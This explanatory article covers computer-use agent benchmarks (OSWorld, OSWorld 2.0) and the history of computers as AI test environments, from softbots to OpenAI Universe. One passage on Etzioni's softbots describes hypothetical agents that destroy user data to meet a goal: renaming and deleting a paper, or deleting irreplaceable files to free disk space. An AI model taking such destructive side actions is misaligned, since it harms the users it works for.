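# The general-purpose computer as a test environment for AI agents, and whether computer tasks measure progress toward general intelligence

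## How an AI agent is tested on a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by operating a computer. It reads the screen, moves the mouse, types and runs commands until it completes the task or stops without finishing. Researchers test these agents by giving them ordinary computer work, such as editing a slide deck or filing an expense claim, on a machine with real software, and then checking the machine's final state. The idea of using computers as a test environment for artificial agents goes back to the early 1990s. Some proponents also argue that an agent able to do whatever people do on a computer would be close to general intelligence, the ability to do well across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

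### The loop of observation and action

In AI research, an agent is any system that chooses its actions based on what it observes. Its environment is everything it observes and acts on during a test, which here means the computer with its software, data and network connection. Today's computer-use agents are built around a model, a large neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. The model cannot click on anything itself, so software called the harness gives it observations, carries out the actions it writes, and sets its tools and limits. An episode is one attempt at one task. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different agents face the same work.

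Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, a widely used benchmark of this kind, describe an episode as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step $t$ the machine is in a state $s_t$, which covers everything about it at that moment: the files on the disk, the open programs, the edits nobody has saved yet, the browser's cookies. The agent never receives $s_t$ itself. It receives an observation $o_t$, usually a screenshot, and returns an action $a_t$, such as a click on a particular pixel. The machine executes the action and passes into a new state, which gives rise to a new observation:

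$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = h(s_{t+1})$$

The operating system and its programs compute the function $f$ by running; nobody writes it out. The function $h$ leaves out most of the state. A screenshot of a spreadsheet shows the cells inside the window, but not the rows further down, the other sheets, or the fact that the copy on the disk is older than the one on the screen. In the conference version of their paper, Xie and colleagues explicitly include such hidden system states in $s$. The agent therefore has to keep track of what it has already seen, and sometimes has to use actions just to look, such as scrolling, opening a menu, or listing a folder.

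The loop runs until the agent declares the task finished or impossible, or reaches the step limit. An evaluator $g$, a program that the benchmark's makers set up for the task, then inspects the final state $s_T$ and returns a score $g(s_T)$ between 0 and 1. The steps themselves are not scored. Xie and colleagues chose this design because several earlier benchmarks compared an agent's moves with a recorded human demonstration, and so marked down correct solutions that took another route.

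Thirty of the original OSWorld tasks are deliberately impossible, for instance because the user asks for a feature that the program lacks. The agent passes these tasks by reporting that they can't be done, so the score depends on its last action rather than on the state of the machine.

### One episode, from instruction to score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, illustrates the OSWorld benchmark with the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Each task has a file that, according to OSWorld's documentation, contains the instruction, a list of set-up steps and a description of the final check. Before the agent begins, the control software starts a virtual machine, a complete computer that runs as a program inside another computer, and restores it from a snapshot, a stored copy of a machine's entire state. The software then carries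 out the set-up steps, so the agent finds the presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint. Xie and colleagues start many tasks partway through like this because people seldom ask for help at an empty desktop. The snapshot gives every agent the same starting point, and the virtual machine protects the real computer from damage if an agent makes a destructive mistake.

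The harness now sends the model the instruction and a first screenshot. In the original experiments, the screen measured 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the model's memory was limited to its three most recent observations and actions. The model answers with a line or two of Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard, using commands such as `click(300, 540)`, `scroll(-200)` and `hotkey('ctrl', 's')`. For the slide task, a sensible agent would scroll to the end of the thumbnail panel, click the second-to-last slide, and open the menu that contains the Duplicate Slide command. The harness sends a new screenshot after each action. A click that lands a few pixels off may select the wrong slide, and the agent can only find this out from the next screenshot. Xie and colleagues found that predicting exact coordinates was one of the main weaknesses of the models they tested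 in 2024.

Even this small task is ambiguous. According to the LibreOffice help page *Duplicate Slide*, the command puts the copy directly after the current slide. An agent that uses it on each of the last two slides, A and then B, ends up with A, A, B, B, but the user may well have wanted A, B, A, B. In *OSWorld-MCP*, an extension of the benchmark, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) ran the task with a longer instruction that specifies A, B, A, B. An agent given only the short instruction has to guess, and a wrong guess counts as a failure, the same as not finding the menu.

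Once the slides look right, the agent saves the file and returns the special action DONE. Until the file is saved, the new slides exist only in the program's memory, and a checker that reads the disk would find the old deck. (For some tasks, OSWorld's own scripts save the file before the check.) One function then copies the finished file out of the virtual machine, and another compares it with a reference file that the task's makers prepared. OSWorld's library includes `compare_pptx_files` for comparing presentations. The episode counts as a success if the two files match in the respects that the function checks.

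Jia and colleagues published the log of a complete run on their version of the task. Their agent could use the mouse and keyboard or call ready-made tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to other programs. It finished in eight actions without using the mouse. It first checked the number of slides, then tried to duplicate the last one and failed because it had given a wrong target position. It repeated both steps, with the same error. The fifth and sixth actions placed the two copies, the seventh saved the file, and the eighth reported success. Since the final deck was correct, the two failed calls and the unusual route did not affect the result.

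### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

Much of the evidence about computer-use agents comes from two benchmarks, OSWorld and its successor, OSWorld 2.0, both led by XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong. The OSWorld figures below come from Xie and colleagues. The figures for OSWorld 2.0 and for the comparison between the two benchmarks come from *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026).

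| | OSWorld (April 2024) | OSWorld 2.0 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369, usually run as 361 | 108 |
| Median human time per task | 112 seconds | about 1.6 hours |
| Applications or services per task, on average | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Agent's work per task, on average | about 30 steps | 318 tool calls |
| Largest step budget in the first published tests | 15 | 500 |
| Scoring | mostly pass or fail | about 27 checkpoints per task |

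Nine computer science students built the first version of OSWorld in about 1,800 working hours. They took most of their tasks from sources of software help such as forums, tutorials and video courses. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite, the image editor GIMP and the mail program Thunderbird. Of the 369 tasks, 268 use a single application and 101 use several. The median task requires at least six actions (clicks, text entries or key commands), according to a count cited by Epoch AI. Filling the background layer of an open image with green takes six. One of the longest tasks, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

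The smaller total of 361 leaves out eight tasks that rely on Google Drive. These often fail to start properly when the network address changes, so XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website permits testers to skip them. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, a team of about ten people worked through some 300 reported problems with instructions, websites and evaluators. The repaired set, OSWorld-Verified, replaced the old one in place, but many people still call it OSWorld. Scores from 2024 and 2026 may therefore refer to noticeably different tests.

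Xie and colleagues obtained the human success rate of 72.36%, which writers often treat as the score an agent needs to match people, by testing computer science students. The students had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. On a sample of 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark confined to websites, human testers under the same conditions got 88% right and took a median of 35 seconds. The students worked on the 2024 tasks before they were repaired, and presumably failed some because the instruction was ambiguous or the evaluator was wrong. An agent that scores above 72% has done better than those students, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with someone who uses LibreOffice every day.

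By 2026 the leading agents had passed that mark, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab and its collaborators responded with 108 much longer workflows. In one, the agent has to file a travel expense claim. It reads the reimbursement guidelines, operates an old-fashioned web portal, works out the correct amount from untidy receipts, and matches the receipts with emails and bank account charges. The form requires employee details that appear only in an earlier report. Halfway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency in the evidence only by asking the user.

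To make such a workflow repeatable, the builders host their own versions of 31 web services, including mail, banking and team chat, where they control every account and message. When the agent asks a question, a second language model plays the user and answers from a limited set of facts. The evaluator still inspects the final state, but checks it against many separate conditions, called checkpoints. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2* page explains the two resulting scores. Binary accuracy, also called binary completion, is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass per task.

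The two-minute time comes from students new to the software, while the 1.6-hour time refers to skilled users, so the gap, a factor of about 48, would probably be wider if the same people had done both. Two annotators completed each OSWorld 2.0 task in full before its release. That is good evidence that people can do the tasks, but it does not give a success rate for people seeing them for the first time.

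The number of tool calls depends on the agent as well as the task, so the time a person takes is a steadier measure of a task's length. The figure of 318 calls comes from Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning effort, in a harness that allowed one call per step. When the harness allowed several calls per step, the same model made 597 calls in about 161 steps. Claude Opus 4.8, limited to one call per step, made 190.

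### Two separate questions

The two benchmarks give an agent much the same kind of machine, but the scores on them are very different. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on the older tasks but completed only 20.6% of the newer ones. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page has since listed Claude Opus 5 at 44.33%, but the newer tasks remain much harder. The older tasks were short, so a high score on them was weak evidence about long ones, and the gap is not a good reason to conclude that computers are a bad place to test agents.

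Whether a computer is a good test environment depends largely on practical conditions. It must offer enough variety, testers must be able to restore the same starting point for every agent, a program must be able to check reliably whether a job is complete, and the available tasks must remain hard as agents improve.

A score on computer tasks indicates general intelligence only if three further claims are true. A large part of human intellectual work must be of a kind that a computer can present, and a few hundred tasks must be able to represent that work. The agent's success must also come from an ability that carries over to unfamiliar problems, where familiarity with spreadsheets and web forms doesn't help. Someone could reject all three claims and still consider the computer the best test environment available.

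## Why the computer was proposed as a test environment

The computer was first proposed in the early 1990s as a place for AI researchers to do their experiments. The larger claim, that success across many programs would measure an agent's general intelligence, became prominent in 2016 with Universe, a platform from the AI company OpenAI.

### Robots or operating systems

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought that AI had gone wrong by avoiding the physical world. His paper *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) discusses early mobile robots such as Shakey, from the late 1960s. Shakey sensed its surroundings and built a model of them, and a planner then used the model to plan the robot's actions without looking at the world again. This design also let other researchers work on planning without a robot, or even data from one. Shakey was extremely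 slow, even though its rooms were mostly static and specially prepared. The builders of these early systems assumed they could move on to changing surroundings once they had solved the static case, but according to Brooks, none of the systems got that far.

Brooks wanted researchers to build complete agents with real sensors and run them in changing environments. He asked for situatedness, meaning that the robot responds to the world around it rather than to a description of it, and for embodiment, meaning that it has a body and immediately senses the effects of its actions. He argued that most of what people do all day is routine and involves little planning, that a complete internal model of the world is impossible to obtain, and that an agent can act competently without one. Brooks traced the opposite approach to Alan Turing, who in the late 1940s considered giving a thinking machine a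 body but recommended games and codebreaking instead, because they "require little contact with the outside world".

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted the goal of building complete agents in real environments, but argued in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed operating systems and databases as other real environments. Experiments there require less money, effort and expertise, and avoid many problems that he considered difficult but peripheral. He feared that, with robots, the mechanics of seeing and moving would distract researchers from the core problems of AI. He described work in software environments as a complement to robotics.

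Etzioni and Brooks disagreed about whether perception and movement are peripheral to intelligence. An operating system can give a program an exact list of the files in a folder, so the program doesn't have to interpret noisy sensor data. Etzioni thought this left researchers more time for planning and reasoning. Brooks thought it removed much of what was worth studying, because he expected that the abilities people share with other animals might show how higher thought is organised. A working software agent could not resolve the disagreement, because it would show only that research on planning can proceed without robots. Today the objection takes the form of a question about how much human intellectual work can be presented on a computer.

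### What the softbots sensed, did and planned

Etzioni's group called its agents softbots, short for software robots. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report that Etzioni, Lesh and Segal began to circulate in November 1992, describes a softbot called Rodney, presumably a joke about Rodney Brooks. It operated in UNIX, an operating system that people control by typing commands. It acted through commands such as `mv`, which moves or renames a file, and `compress`, which shrinks one. It got information through others, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, and `pwd`, which reports the folder the user is in. Rodney could watch a bulletin board and display any new post containing the word "bicycle". It could also keep every file in a shared folder readable by a group of co-authors, or wait until midnight and compress all files over 10 megabytes that had been unchanged for a week.

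Classical planning programs assumed complete and correct information about the world, which UNIX did not provide. No agent could know the names of all the files on all the machines it could reach, and what it did know soon went out of date as people logged in and renamed or deleted files. The group therefore wrote a planning language in which a statement could be true, false or unknown. The language also separated a command's effects on the world from its effects on the agent's knowledge. For instance, the command `wc` counts the characters, words and lines in a file. It changes nothing, but it provides counts that the planner cannot know until the command runs.

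This separation guards against a planner changing the thing it was asked to find. Suppose the user wants the file called `core-dump`, the usual name for the file a crashed program leaves behind. A planner that only has to make the statement "this file is named core-dump" true could take the user's unfinished paper, `paper.tex`, and rename it. If the next step is to delete the file with that name, the user loses the paper. Etzioni and colleagues marked such goals `find-out`, meaning the agent must discover the answer without altering it. The mark `hands-off` barred Rodney from changing something at all, and could stop it from deleting any file. More than thirty years later, anyone who scores an agent by the final state of a machine has to watch for the same mistake.

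A planner with incomplete information can prepare for every possibility, guess and start again if the guess is wrong, or pause planning to gather information. It can't prepare for every possibility on an unfamiliar machine, because the possible folders can't be listed in advance. Guessing makes little sense when the task is to locate a file. Rodney took the third approach. It ran part of a plan, added what it learned, and continued planning. Its planner descended from an algorithm proven to find a correct plan whenever one existed, but the proof no longer held once the program began to act before the plan was finished. When a command failed, Rodney went back to its last choice and tried an alternative, without investigating the cause.

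A later version worked across the Internet. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described how it could find the e-mail address of the researcher David McAllester. The directory service netfind could supply the address only if the agent also gave a city or an institution. So the softbot first searched bibliographic databases for a technical report by McAllester, read the institution from it, and passed that to netfind. The planner assembled this sequence without a script, using descriptions of what each service needed and returned.

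Users gave the softbot goals by filling in a form, which the software translated into logic. The softbot therefore didn't have to understand English, but requests could still be ambiguous. Etzioni and Weld gave the example "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU", meaning Carnegie Mellon University. Even if the softbot had a record of one Mitchell there, it could not infer that there was only one. It could find them all with a single command, `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, and ask the user to choose if there were several. It then recorded that its list of Mitchells there was complete. Without "at CMU", it would have had to search the entire Internet, so it first estimated how much work a search would take and, if it was a lot, asked the user for a workplace, a city or a field of interest.

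Etzioni and Weld worried about side effects. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90% could delete irreplaceable documents, and its plan would still be correct by the planner's standard. They wanted softbots to refuse destructive changes, put things back as they found them, use scarce resources sparingly, and block human actions with unintended consequences. They described these ideas as preliminary and had not yet implemented them.

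The softbots therefore raised serious research problems on cheap equipment, much as Etzioni had promised, but they were much weaker evidence of general ability, because a person had to write a logical model and rules to guide the search for every new Internet service. Rodney's designers had encoded a little over forty commands, so its abilities depended heavily on what they had already described. Coen (1994), who was developing a rival system at MIT, agreed in *Software agents are a testbed for other realms in Core AI* that software agents were an ideal foundation for AI research but rejected Etzioni's arguments for this view. Coen noted that the softbots worked at the level of UNIX commands and seemed to deal only with their owners.

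### A real environment or a controlled one

Etzioni's reply to Brooks appeared in the winter 1993 issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 14, No. 4). The next article, by Steve Hanks, Martha Pollack and Paul Cohen, discussed benchmarks, test beds and controlled experiments. A test bed is an environment in which researchers can vary the conditions and observe how an agent copes. Pollack had helped build a well-known one, Tileworld. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presented a simulated robot in a simulated world that changed unpredictably. Researchers could adjust the settings of both to find out which way of reasoning worked best in which conditions.

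Hanks doubted that the results of two Tileworld experiments meant much. The agents had at most four basic actions, perfect and free information, and goals that were all alike, and they didn't have to consider the indirect effects of their actions. Hanks said that the agents' planning method was feasible only because the world was so simple. He thought researchers who drew lessons from such a world also had to argue that the features they had isolated would behave the same way without the simplifications.

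Most of these complaints do not apply to UNIX. It has many commands, collecting information takes time, and an action can have serious indirect effects, as in the full-disk example. But a real environment is harder to control. An experimenter on a live network cannot slow the rate of change while holding everything else fixed, or have the same people log in at the same times the next day.

Cohen (1995) argued in *Ecological Validity*, a section of a textbook on experimental methods, that experiments can be controlled even in complex settings. Psychologists, for example, run experiments on people, who are also complex. An experimenter can treat most factors as noise and handle them by random sampling instead of fixing each one. For agents, this means using many tasks and many attempts so that chance differences average out. OSWorld's snapshots also improve control by resetting the computer,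 but they cannot reset websites that somebody else runs.

### Universe and the claim about general intelligence

The first softbots typed commands. In *User Interface Softbots*, St. Amant and Zettlemoyer (2000) instead let an agent use programs as a person does. Image-processing software turned the pixels on the display into a list of visible objects, a separate program decided what to do, and other modules produced the mouse and keyboard actions.

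OpenAI applied the same idea on a much larger scale. In December 2016, then a one-year-old nonprofit, it announced *Universe*, a platform for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence" on games, websites and other applications. The agents were to learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that lead to a numerical reward.

Each environment ran in a container, a package that holds a program with everything it needs to run. The agent operated the program through remote desktop software, which lets a user control one computer from another. It received an image of the 1024-by-768-pixel screen up to 60 times a second and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements. OpenAI didn't need a program's source code or access to its internals, so in principle anything a person could operate on a screen could become an environment, including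 a spreadsheet or a photo editor. The programs ran in real time, and OpenAI warned in the documentation that the agent could therefore take no "thinking breaks".

The thousand environments of the first release were mainly Flash games, small games played in a web browser. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward. Old Atari games and 80 small browser tasks brought the total with a reward to a few hundred. Rewards were scarce because games store their scores in memory in too many different ways for a general tool to find them. OpenAI therefore trained a neural network to read the score off the screen, since ordinary text-recognition software had failed on the strange fonts and moving backgrounds. This worked only where the screen displayed a score. An inbox or a spreadsheet doesn't display one, so somebody would have to write a test of success for tasks like these.

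OpenAI's first trial was Pong, a table-tennis game scored from −21 to 21 and one of the easiest on the Atari. OpenAI's starter agent reached +17 after an hour of training, while people who played the same version scored −11. OpenAI ran the trial to check that its setup worked and that an agent could learn quick, precise movements despite connection delays. The result is little evidence of general intelligence, and OpenAI did not present it as such.

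The argument about general intelligence concerned transfer, the use of experience from one task to learn another. OpenAI pointed out that AlphaGo, which had beaten the world champion at the board game Go, could do nothing sensible outside Go. Agents usually began each new task from scratch and went through tens of millions of random trials. OpenAI reasoned that experience of a wide range of tasks would give an agent knowledge and strategies it could reuse. It said that a single agent that quickly mastered unfamiliar, difficult environments in this way would be "a major step towards general intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, set a similar condition in MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016), saying that the agent had to succeed by applying what it already knew.

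A high score did not prove that an agent could transfer what it had learned, because it could have learned each of a thousand games separately. To test for transfer, OpenAI promised a benchmark within weeks, modeled on ImageNet, a collection of photographs for testing image recognition. Its designers had deliberately made the ImageNet test nearly impossible, yet error rates fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016.

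The comparison between Universe and ImageNet had two weaknesses. ImageNet gave every laboratory the same test, while Universe launched as a collection of environments without a comparable test. Progress on ImageNet had also produced systems that OpenAI classed as narrow. Systems can therefore master a difficult benchmark without being general, and OpenAI's case rested on the variety of the tasks and on evidence of transfer between them.

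### What became of Universe

OpenAI later marked the Universe software as deprecated and directed users to its replacement, Retro, without giving a reason in the notice. In April 2018, OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) invited researchers to train algorithms on one set of video game levels, then tested them on levels they had not been trained on. This tested transfer, but far more narrowly than the 2016 plan, since the levels came from the Sonic the Hedgehog games. In June, OpenAI's *Retro Contest: Results* (2018) reported a best score of 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. The top entries had tuned or extended existing algorithms.

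The new software also reversed some of Universe's main design choices. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), the technical report on the Sonic benchmark, explains that Retro ran games in emulators, programs that imitate an old console. For each game, a data file recorded where the console's memory held information such as the score, so the reward could be exact without reading the score off the screen. Saved states let every attempt begin from exactly the same point. With this design, researchers gave up the promise that any program on a computer could be an environment.

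Andrej Karpathy, who worked on the web-page part of Universe, later said the project did not succeed because it was "way too early" (interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, 2025). He explained that an agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses enormous amounts of computing and learns nothing.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose that a web form takes three clicks in the right order, each on a button of 100 by 30 pixels. On Universe's screen, a random click lands on a given button with probability

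$$p = \frac{100 \times 30}{1024 \times 768} \approx 0.0038$$

and three correct clicks in a row have probability $p^3 \approx 5.6 \times 10^{-8}$, or about one attempt in 18 million. Until that attempt comes along, the agent has no success to learn from. A racing game is much kinder, because the score starts to rise as soon as the car moves forward.

Karpathy was recalling events from nine years earlier, and he says he had always been suspicious of games as a route to general intelligence and would have preferred an agent that could do something like an accountant's job. But his explanation fits what OpenAI reported at the launch in 2016. Reinforcement learning had trouble finding any success on some browser tasks, and agents could solve these tasks after imitating recordings of people.

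Karpathy thought the missing piece was a model that already had some grasp of what it was looking at, which large language models later provided. Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's later computer-use agents, gave a compatible account in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* (2025). The computer-use part of that agent was code-named "World of Bits 2", after the browser tasks in Universe. Chu attributed the change to the scale of training, and guessed that computing power had increased by a factor of something like 100,000. Chu also said that reinforcement learning works only once a model can complete basic tasks, and that reaching this point had taken the team two or three years.

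### From recorded websites to language models

The original *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) grew out of Universe's browser tasks. Shi and colleagues wanted agents to work on real websites, which are more varied than games but change from day to day. They paid online workers to write questions that a website could answer and to demonstrate the answers with mouse and keyboard. During the demonstrations, they recorded the traffic between the browser and the site so that an agent could later work on an offline copy. Working offline also kept agents from affecting the real sites. For example, one of Universe's tasks was to look for a flight, and OpenAI did not want to book hundreds of real flights.

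A recording contains only the pages that somebody requested while it was being made, so an agent that takes a sensible but different route may click on a link whose page was never recorded. OSWorld 2.0 later avoided this problem by running its own working versions of web services. On the recorded sites and the smaller tasks, Shi and colleagues used imitation and reinforcement learning to get agents to succeed at a range of tasks, but concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". The Decoder recalled that line in *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities* when ChatGPT agent appeared.

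The smaller tasks had more influence than the recorded sites. They ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a mock e-mail program. OpenAI had compared them to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used as a first exercise in image recognition. Researchers later enlarged the set of tasks and called it MiniWoB++, and for several years it was the standard test of agents that use web pages.

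In 2022 Peter Humphreys and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built an agent that matched human performance on MiniWoB++, on average across the tasks. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* describes how the agent first learned to imitate about 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks, recorded by 77 people, and then improved by reinforcement learning. The paper also reports strong evidence of transfer, meaning that training on many tasks together helped the agent with the individual ones. OpenAI had hoped for something like this in 2016, but these tasks were tiny and shared the same kinds of buttons, lists and text boxes, so the result did not show that an agent could master an unfamiliar program. The average can also hide tasks at which the agent was still much worse than people.

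A year later, in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023), Geunwoo Kim, Pierre Baldi and Stephen McAleer gave the tasks to a language model that had learned mainly from text. Their program had the model propose a plan, look for faults in it, and write a better one before acting. It did better on MiniWoB++ than earlier systems, using no task-specific reward and only a handful of demonstrations per task instead of tens of thousands.

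With Universe, OpenAI had expected an agent to become more general by practising on many programs. The agents of 2023 instead got most of their ability from text that people had written for other purposes, and researchers used the computer to find out what they could do. Practice on computers then returned as a second stage. Edward Sun, another member of the ChatGPT agent team, told Sequoia Capital that training had involved hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once. Sun also said, without giving figures, that skills such as research and making slides had helped one another.

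### The advantages claimed, and the doubts of the time

Supporters of the computer as a test environment made five main claims for it between 1992 and 2018. Each is listed here with the most serious doubt raised about it in those years.

- A computer gives access to a huge range of tasks. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that an agent that did well across a rich enough collection would have "to have learned something general". But *Gotta Learn Fast* cautioned that very different games may not allow large gains from transfer. An agent could then be good at reusing its experience and still gain little on the test, because the tasks have too little in common.

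- People made the tasks for other people, so they have a realism that purpose-built games lack. Emma Brunskill, a specialist in reinforcement learning then at Carnegie Mellon University, was excited by Universe but thought its tasks were "a little cordoned off from society". An agent that learns by trial and error makes a great many errors, which cost nothing in a Flash game. In teaching they would be intolerable, and Brunskill did not want a million students to miss out on fractions while a program experimented.

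- People and agents can use the same screen, keyboard and mouse, which gives a human baseline. OpenAI's own Pong result shows how misleading this can be. The game ran at four times its normal speed, and OpenAI attributed the poor human score to that. The agent had beaten people at a version of Pong too fast for human reactions.

- Experiments in software are cheap and need little special expertise. Brooks had already objected to choosing problems on such grounds. He argued that the limits of the available computers had shaped much of the landmark research on thought, and that researchers had gone on to mistake the results of those limits for principles. Cheap experiments can fill a field with work on whatever happens to be easy to run.

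- Researchers can put the machine back into the same state before every attempt. Cohen warned that this kind of control can lead to results with no bearing on ordinary life. He quoted the psychologist Ulric Neisser on experiments that flash an image at someone for a fraction of a second. The person has no surroundings to draw on and can do nothing except start and stop the trials, so the findings may reveal little about how people normally see. An agent that always meets a freshly restored computer never has to live with the consequences of what it did yesterday.

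## What "open-ended" and "non-stationary" mean for computer tasks

Something is open-ended if it has no fixed limit, and non-stationary if the rules behind it change over time. Researchers apply both words to computer tasks, often without saying what has no limit or which rules change. A list of 369 tasks can be open-ended in one sense and closed in another. Similarly, a computer that looks unpredictable to an agent may follow rules that never change.

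### Four senses of "open-ended"

Xie and colleagues describe OSWorld's tasks as open-ended because they can involve any application. This open-endedness comes from the computer itself, since a tester can always install another program and write a task for it. The published tasks are narrower and mostly use eight applications, plus basic tools such as the file manager and the terminal.

"Open-ended" can also describe a supply of tasks with no fixed list. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks using four language-model agents working in sequence. The agents plan a task, build a small website for it, add nuisances such as pop-ups and network delays, and check in a browser that the task has a solution. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed the check. Those 934 are a fixed list, but the software can generate more. An endless supply may still offer little variety. For example,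 a program could generate endless tasks that differ only in the random name an agent must give a file.

In a third sense, a single task is open-ended if many results would be acceptable. "Reply politely to this customer" has many good answers, while "rename this file to budget.xlsx" has one. *OSWorld 2.0* includes both kinds. When ordinary code can't judge the result, as with the tone of an email or the look of an edited image, a language model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about it. These checklists account for 11.53% of the total score.

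The strictest sense comes from research on evolution and artificial life, where scientists study processes that keep producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give it a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which could be tasks, designs or successive versions of an agent. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts tries to predict a later one, $X_T$, and $\ell(t,T)$ measures the error. The sequence is novel if

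$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words, however far ahead the observer looks, something harder to predict comes later still. The sequence is learnable if seeing more of it always improves the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t<t'<T$$

A system is open-ended for that observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. A television showing random static isn't open-ended, because the observer soon learns the statistics of static and then sees nothing new. The file-renaming program fails for the same reason. A television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of static stays novel, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

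Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. An engineering student could keep learning from its designs, but a mouse would understand none of them and an alien expert might find none of them new. They also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants, developed little that was new after about a month, because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was too small. The number of possible tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long they will stay interesting.

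The rules of Go never change, but Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because its successive versions kept producing artifacts, in this case strategies, that human experts had not seen before and could learn from.

A fixed list of 369 tasks can be open-ended in OSWorld's own sense, because its environment accepts any application, and some of its tasks may allow several good results. But the list can't supply unlimited tasks, and the tasks themselves can't meet the strict definition for long, because nothing follows the last one. An agent that trained on the list might keep developing new strategies, as AlphaGo did, but AlphaGo practised against an opponent that improved along with it, while a spreadsheet does not get harder as the agent improves.

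### Telling change apart from hidden state and chance

The model of an episode given earlier had a function $f$ that produced exactly one next state. To allow for chance, replace it with a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Let $g$ be the scoring rule and $D$ the distribution from which the tasks come, and let each of them depend on the date $d$. A test is stationary if

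$$p_d = p_{d'}, \qquad g_d = g_{d'}, \qquad D_d = D_{d'} \qquad \text{for all dates } d, d'$$

and non-stationary if any of the three differs between two dates. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general version, in which the agent's observations and available actions can change too. They also classify change by its cause. Passive change happens whatever the agent does, active change depends on the agent's actions, and hybrid change combines the two.

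Randomness alone does not make a test non-stationary. If a page fails to load one time in twenty all year, the outcome varies but the failure rate stays the same. The test becomes non-stationary if that rate changes, for example by rising to one in five.

Hidden state is harder to distinguish from changing rules. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that a process whose transitions or rewards change can be described as a stationary one whose state includes the time, which the agent can't see. *Forager* (2026), a paper on a small test environment for continual learning, treats changing rewards this way, as a kind of limited observation. Whether something counts as changed rules or hidden state therefore depends on how the tester defines the state.

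In computer benchmarks, the snapshot provides a natural way to distinguish non-stationarity from hidden state or chance. A tester can restore the same snapshot on two dates, repeat the same actions many times on each date, and compare how often each result occurs. If the frequencies match, any surprising results came from hidden state or chance. If they differ, the test is non-stationary.

**A redesigned website** fails this check, because the same click now leads to a different page. A redesign can also break the scoring. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task that asks for a cheap New York hotel on TripAdvisor. The evaluator looks for elements at exact positions in the page's structure, so after a redesign it could reject an agent that found the right hotel.

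A software update usually doesn't make a benchmark non-stationary. A program's code is stored on the disk, so an update changes the computer's state, and restoring the snapshot undoes it. The rules change only when the benchmark's makers build a new snapshot with newer software, and scores from before and after that change come from different tests. On a person's own computer, updates stay in place because nobody restores the old version.

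A task can also be stationary if an email arrives partway through, provided that it arrives under the same conditions in every attempt. The waiting message is then part of the hidden state, though the agent still has to notice it and revise its work. *OSWorld 2.0* labels such tasks "dynamic environment", which avoids confusing them with non-stationary ones, and applies the label to ten of its 108 tasks. Up to six others (tasks can have several labels) involve "streaming interaction", where the screen changes between the agent's observation and its action, as when a pop-up moves before the agent can click on it.

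A site that blocks automated visitors can be stationary or non-stationary. It is stationary if it challenges a constant share of visitors at random. But *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on web agents, found that bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased, so its tests on one benchmark left two minutes between episodes on the same site. Khetarpal and colleagues call this kind of change active. The site presumably keeps its visitor records on its own server, so restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine would not reset them, and the tenth agent may face more frequent checks than the first.

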